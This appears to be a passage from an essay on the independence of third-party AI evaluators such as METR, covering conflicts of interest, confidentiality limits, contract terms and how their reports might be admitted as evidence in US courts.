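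*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require many of these people to recuse themselves. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and received an offer, but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

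Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and a comparison with the Toyota case supports him. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 person-weeks. Barr's seven engineers had roughly 18 months with Toyota's code. Even if they spent only half their time on it, that is about 270 person-weeks, nearly ten times as much, on a far simpler system.

The developer's power to end access is a more serious problem than friendship because it affects even evaluators with no personal ties. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR (2026) also sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model. This protects the companies' secrets, but it may also prevent a METR employee from telling a claimant's lawyer that a relevant test exists. A court order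 can override a private promise of confidentiality, but the lawyer first has to know whom to question.

The conflict rules from the implant litigation would probably exclude METR's staff from a panel judging Anthropic or OpenAI. The rules might also keep them from judging a rival, since METR has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and advises the EU's AI Office. A judge would do better to use them as disclosed technical advisers, who can identify the right records and tests, and to ask someone with fewer ties for the final opinion. Members of the EU's scientific panel would be good candidates where their confidentiality duties allow, because they don't need a developer's goodwill to keep their positions.

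Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor would have little to verify. She would rather have companies publish the evidence and let many people argue about it. This is a good argument against relying on a single trusted evaluator, but it applies less to ordinary product failures, such as missed drug interactions, which testers can count.

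Companies could make evaluators more independent by changing a few terms in their contracts. An evaluator should have access for a fixed period that the company cannot cut short because of criticism, and should keep a sealed copy of the evidence. The contract should also say that staff may testify when a court asks them to. If a developer refused these terms and still called the evaluator independent, opposing lawyers could ask why it had refused.

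### Using the reports in court

In US federal courts an evaluator's report is normally hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. The usual solution is to have someone who wrote the report testify and face cross-examination. An expert hired to testify must disclose the facts and data behind an opinion, so METR's estimate about Anthropic would be hard to use unless Anthropic released the redacted evidence under a protective order. Another expert can rely on such a report if specialists in the field would reasonably do so, though the jury might not get to read it.

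Findings from an official investigation are easier to get admitted as evidence. Federal rules let a civil court admit a public agency's factual findings unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A report from the Commerce Department's testing centre might qualify, but an opposing lawyer would certainly bring up the White House's informal contacts with the centre's staff.

A claimant can avoid the hearsay problem by using a report to show what the company knew. In early 2026 METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. If one of those reports described a failure that later hurt someone, the claimant could use it to prove that the company had been warned, even if METR got some details wrong. A company can also make a report usable by endorsing it. White wrote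 to the committee that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions, and a court could treat that as the company's own admission.

Vetted researchers may use a platform's data only for research into systemic risks, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). They therefore could not run a new analysis for one injured teenager's lawsuit, but they could testify about a study they had already published. The platform could check the study's result against its own records, but the teenager's other experts could not unless the court ordered the platform to give them the same data.
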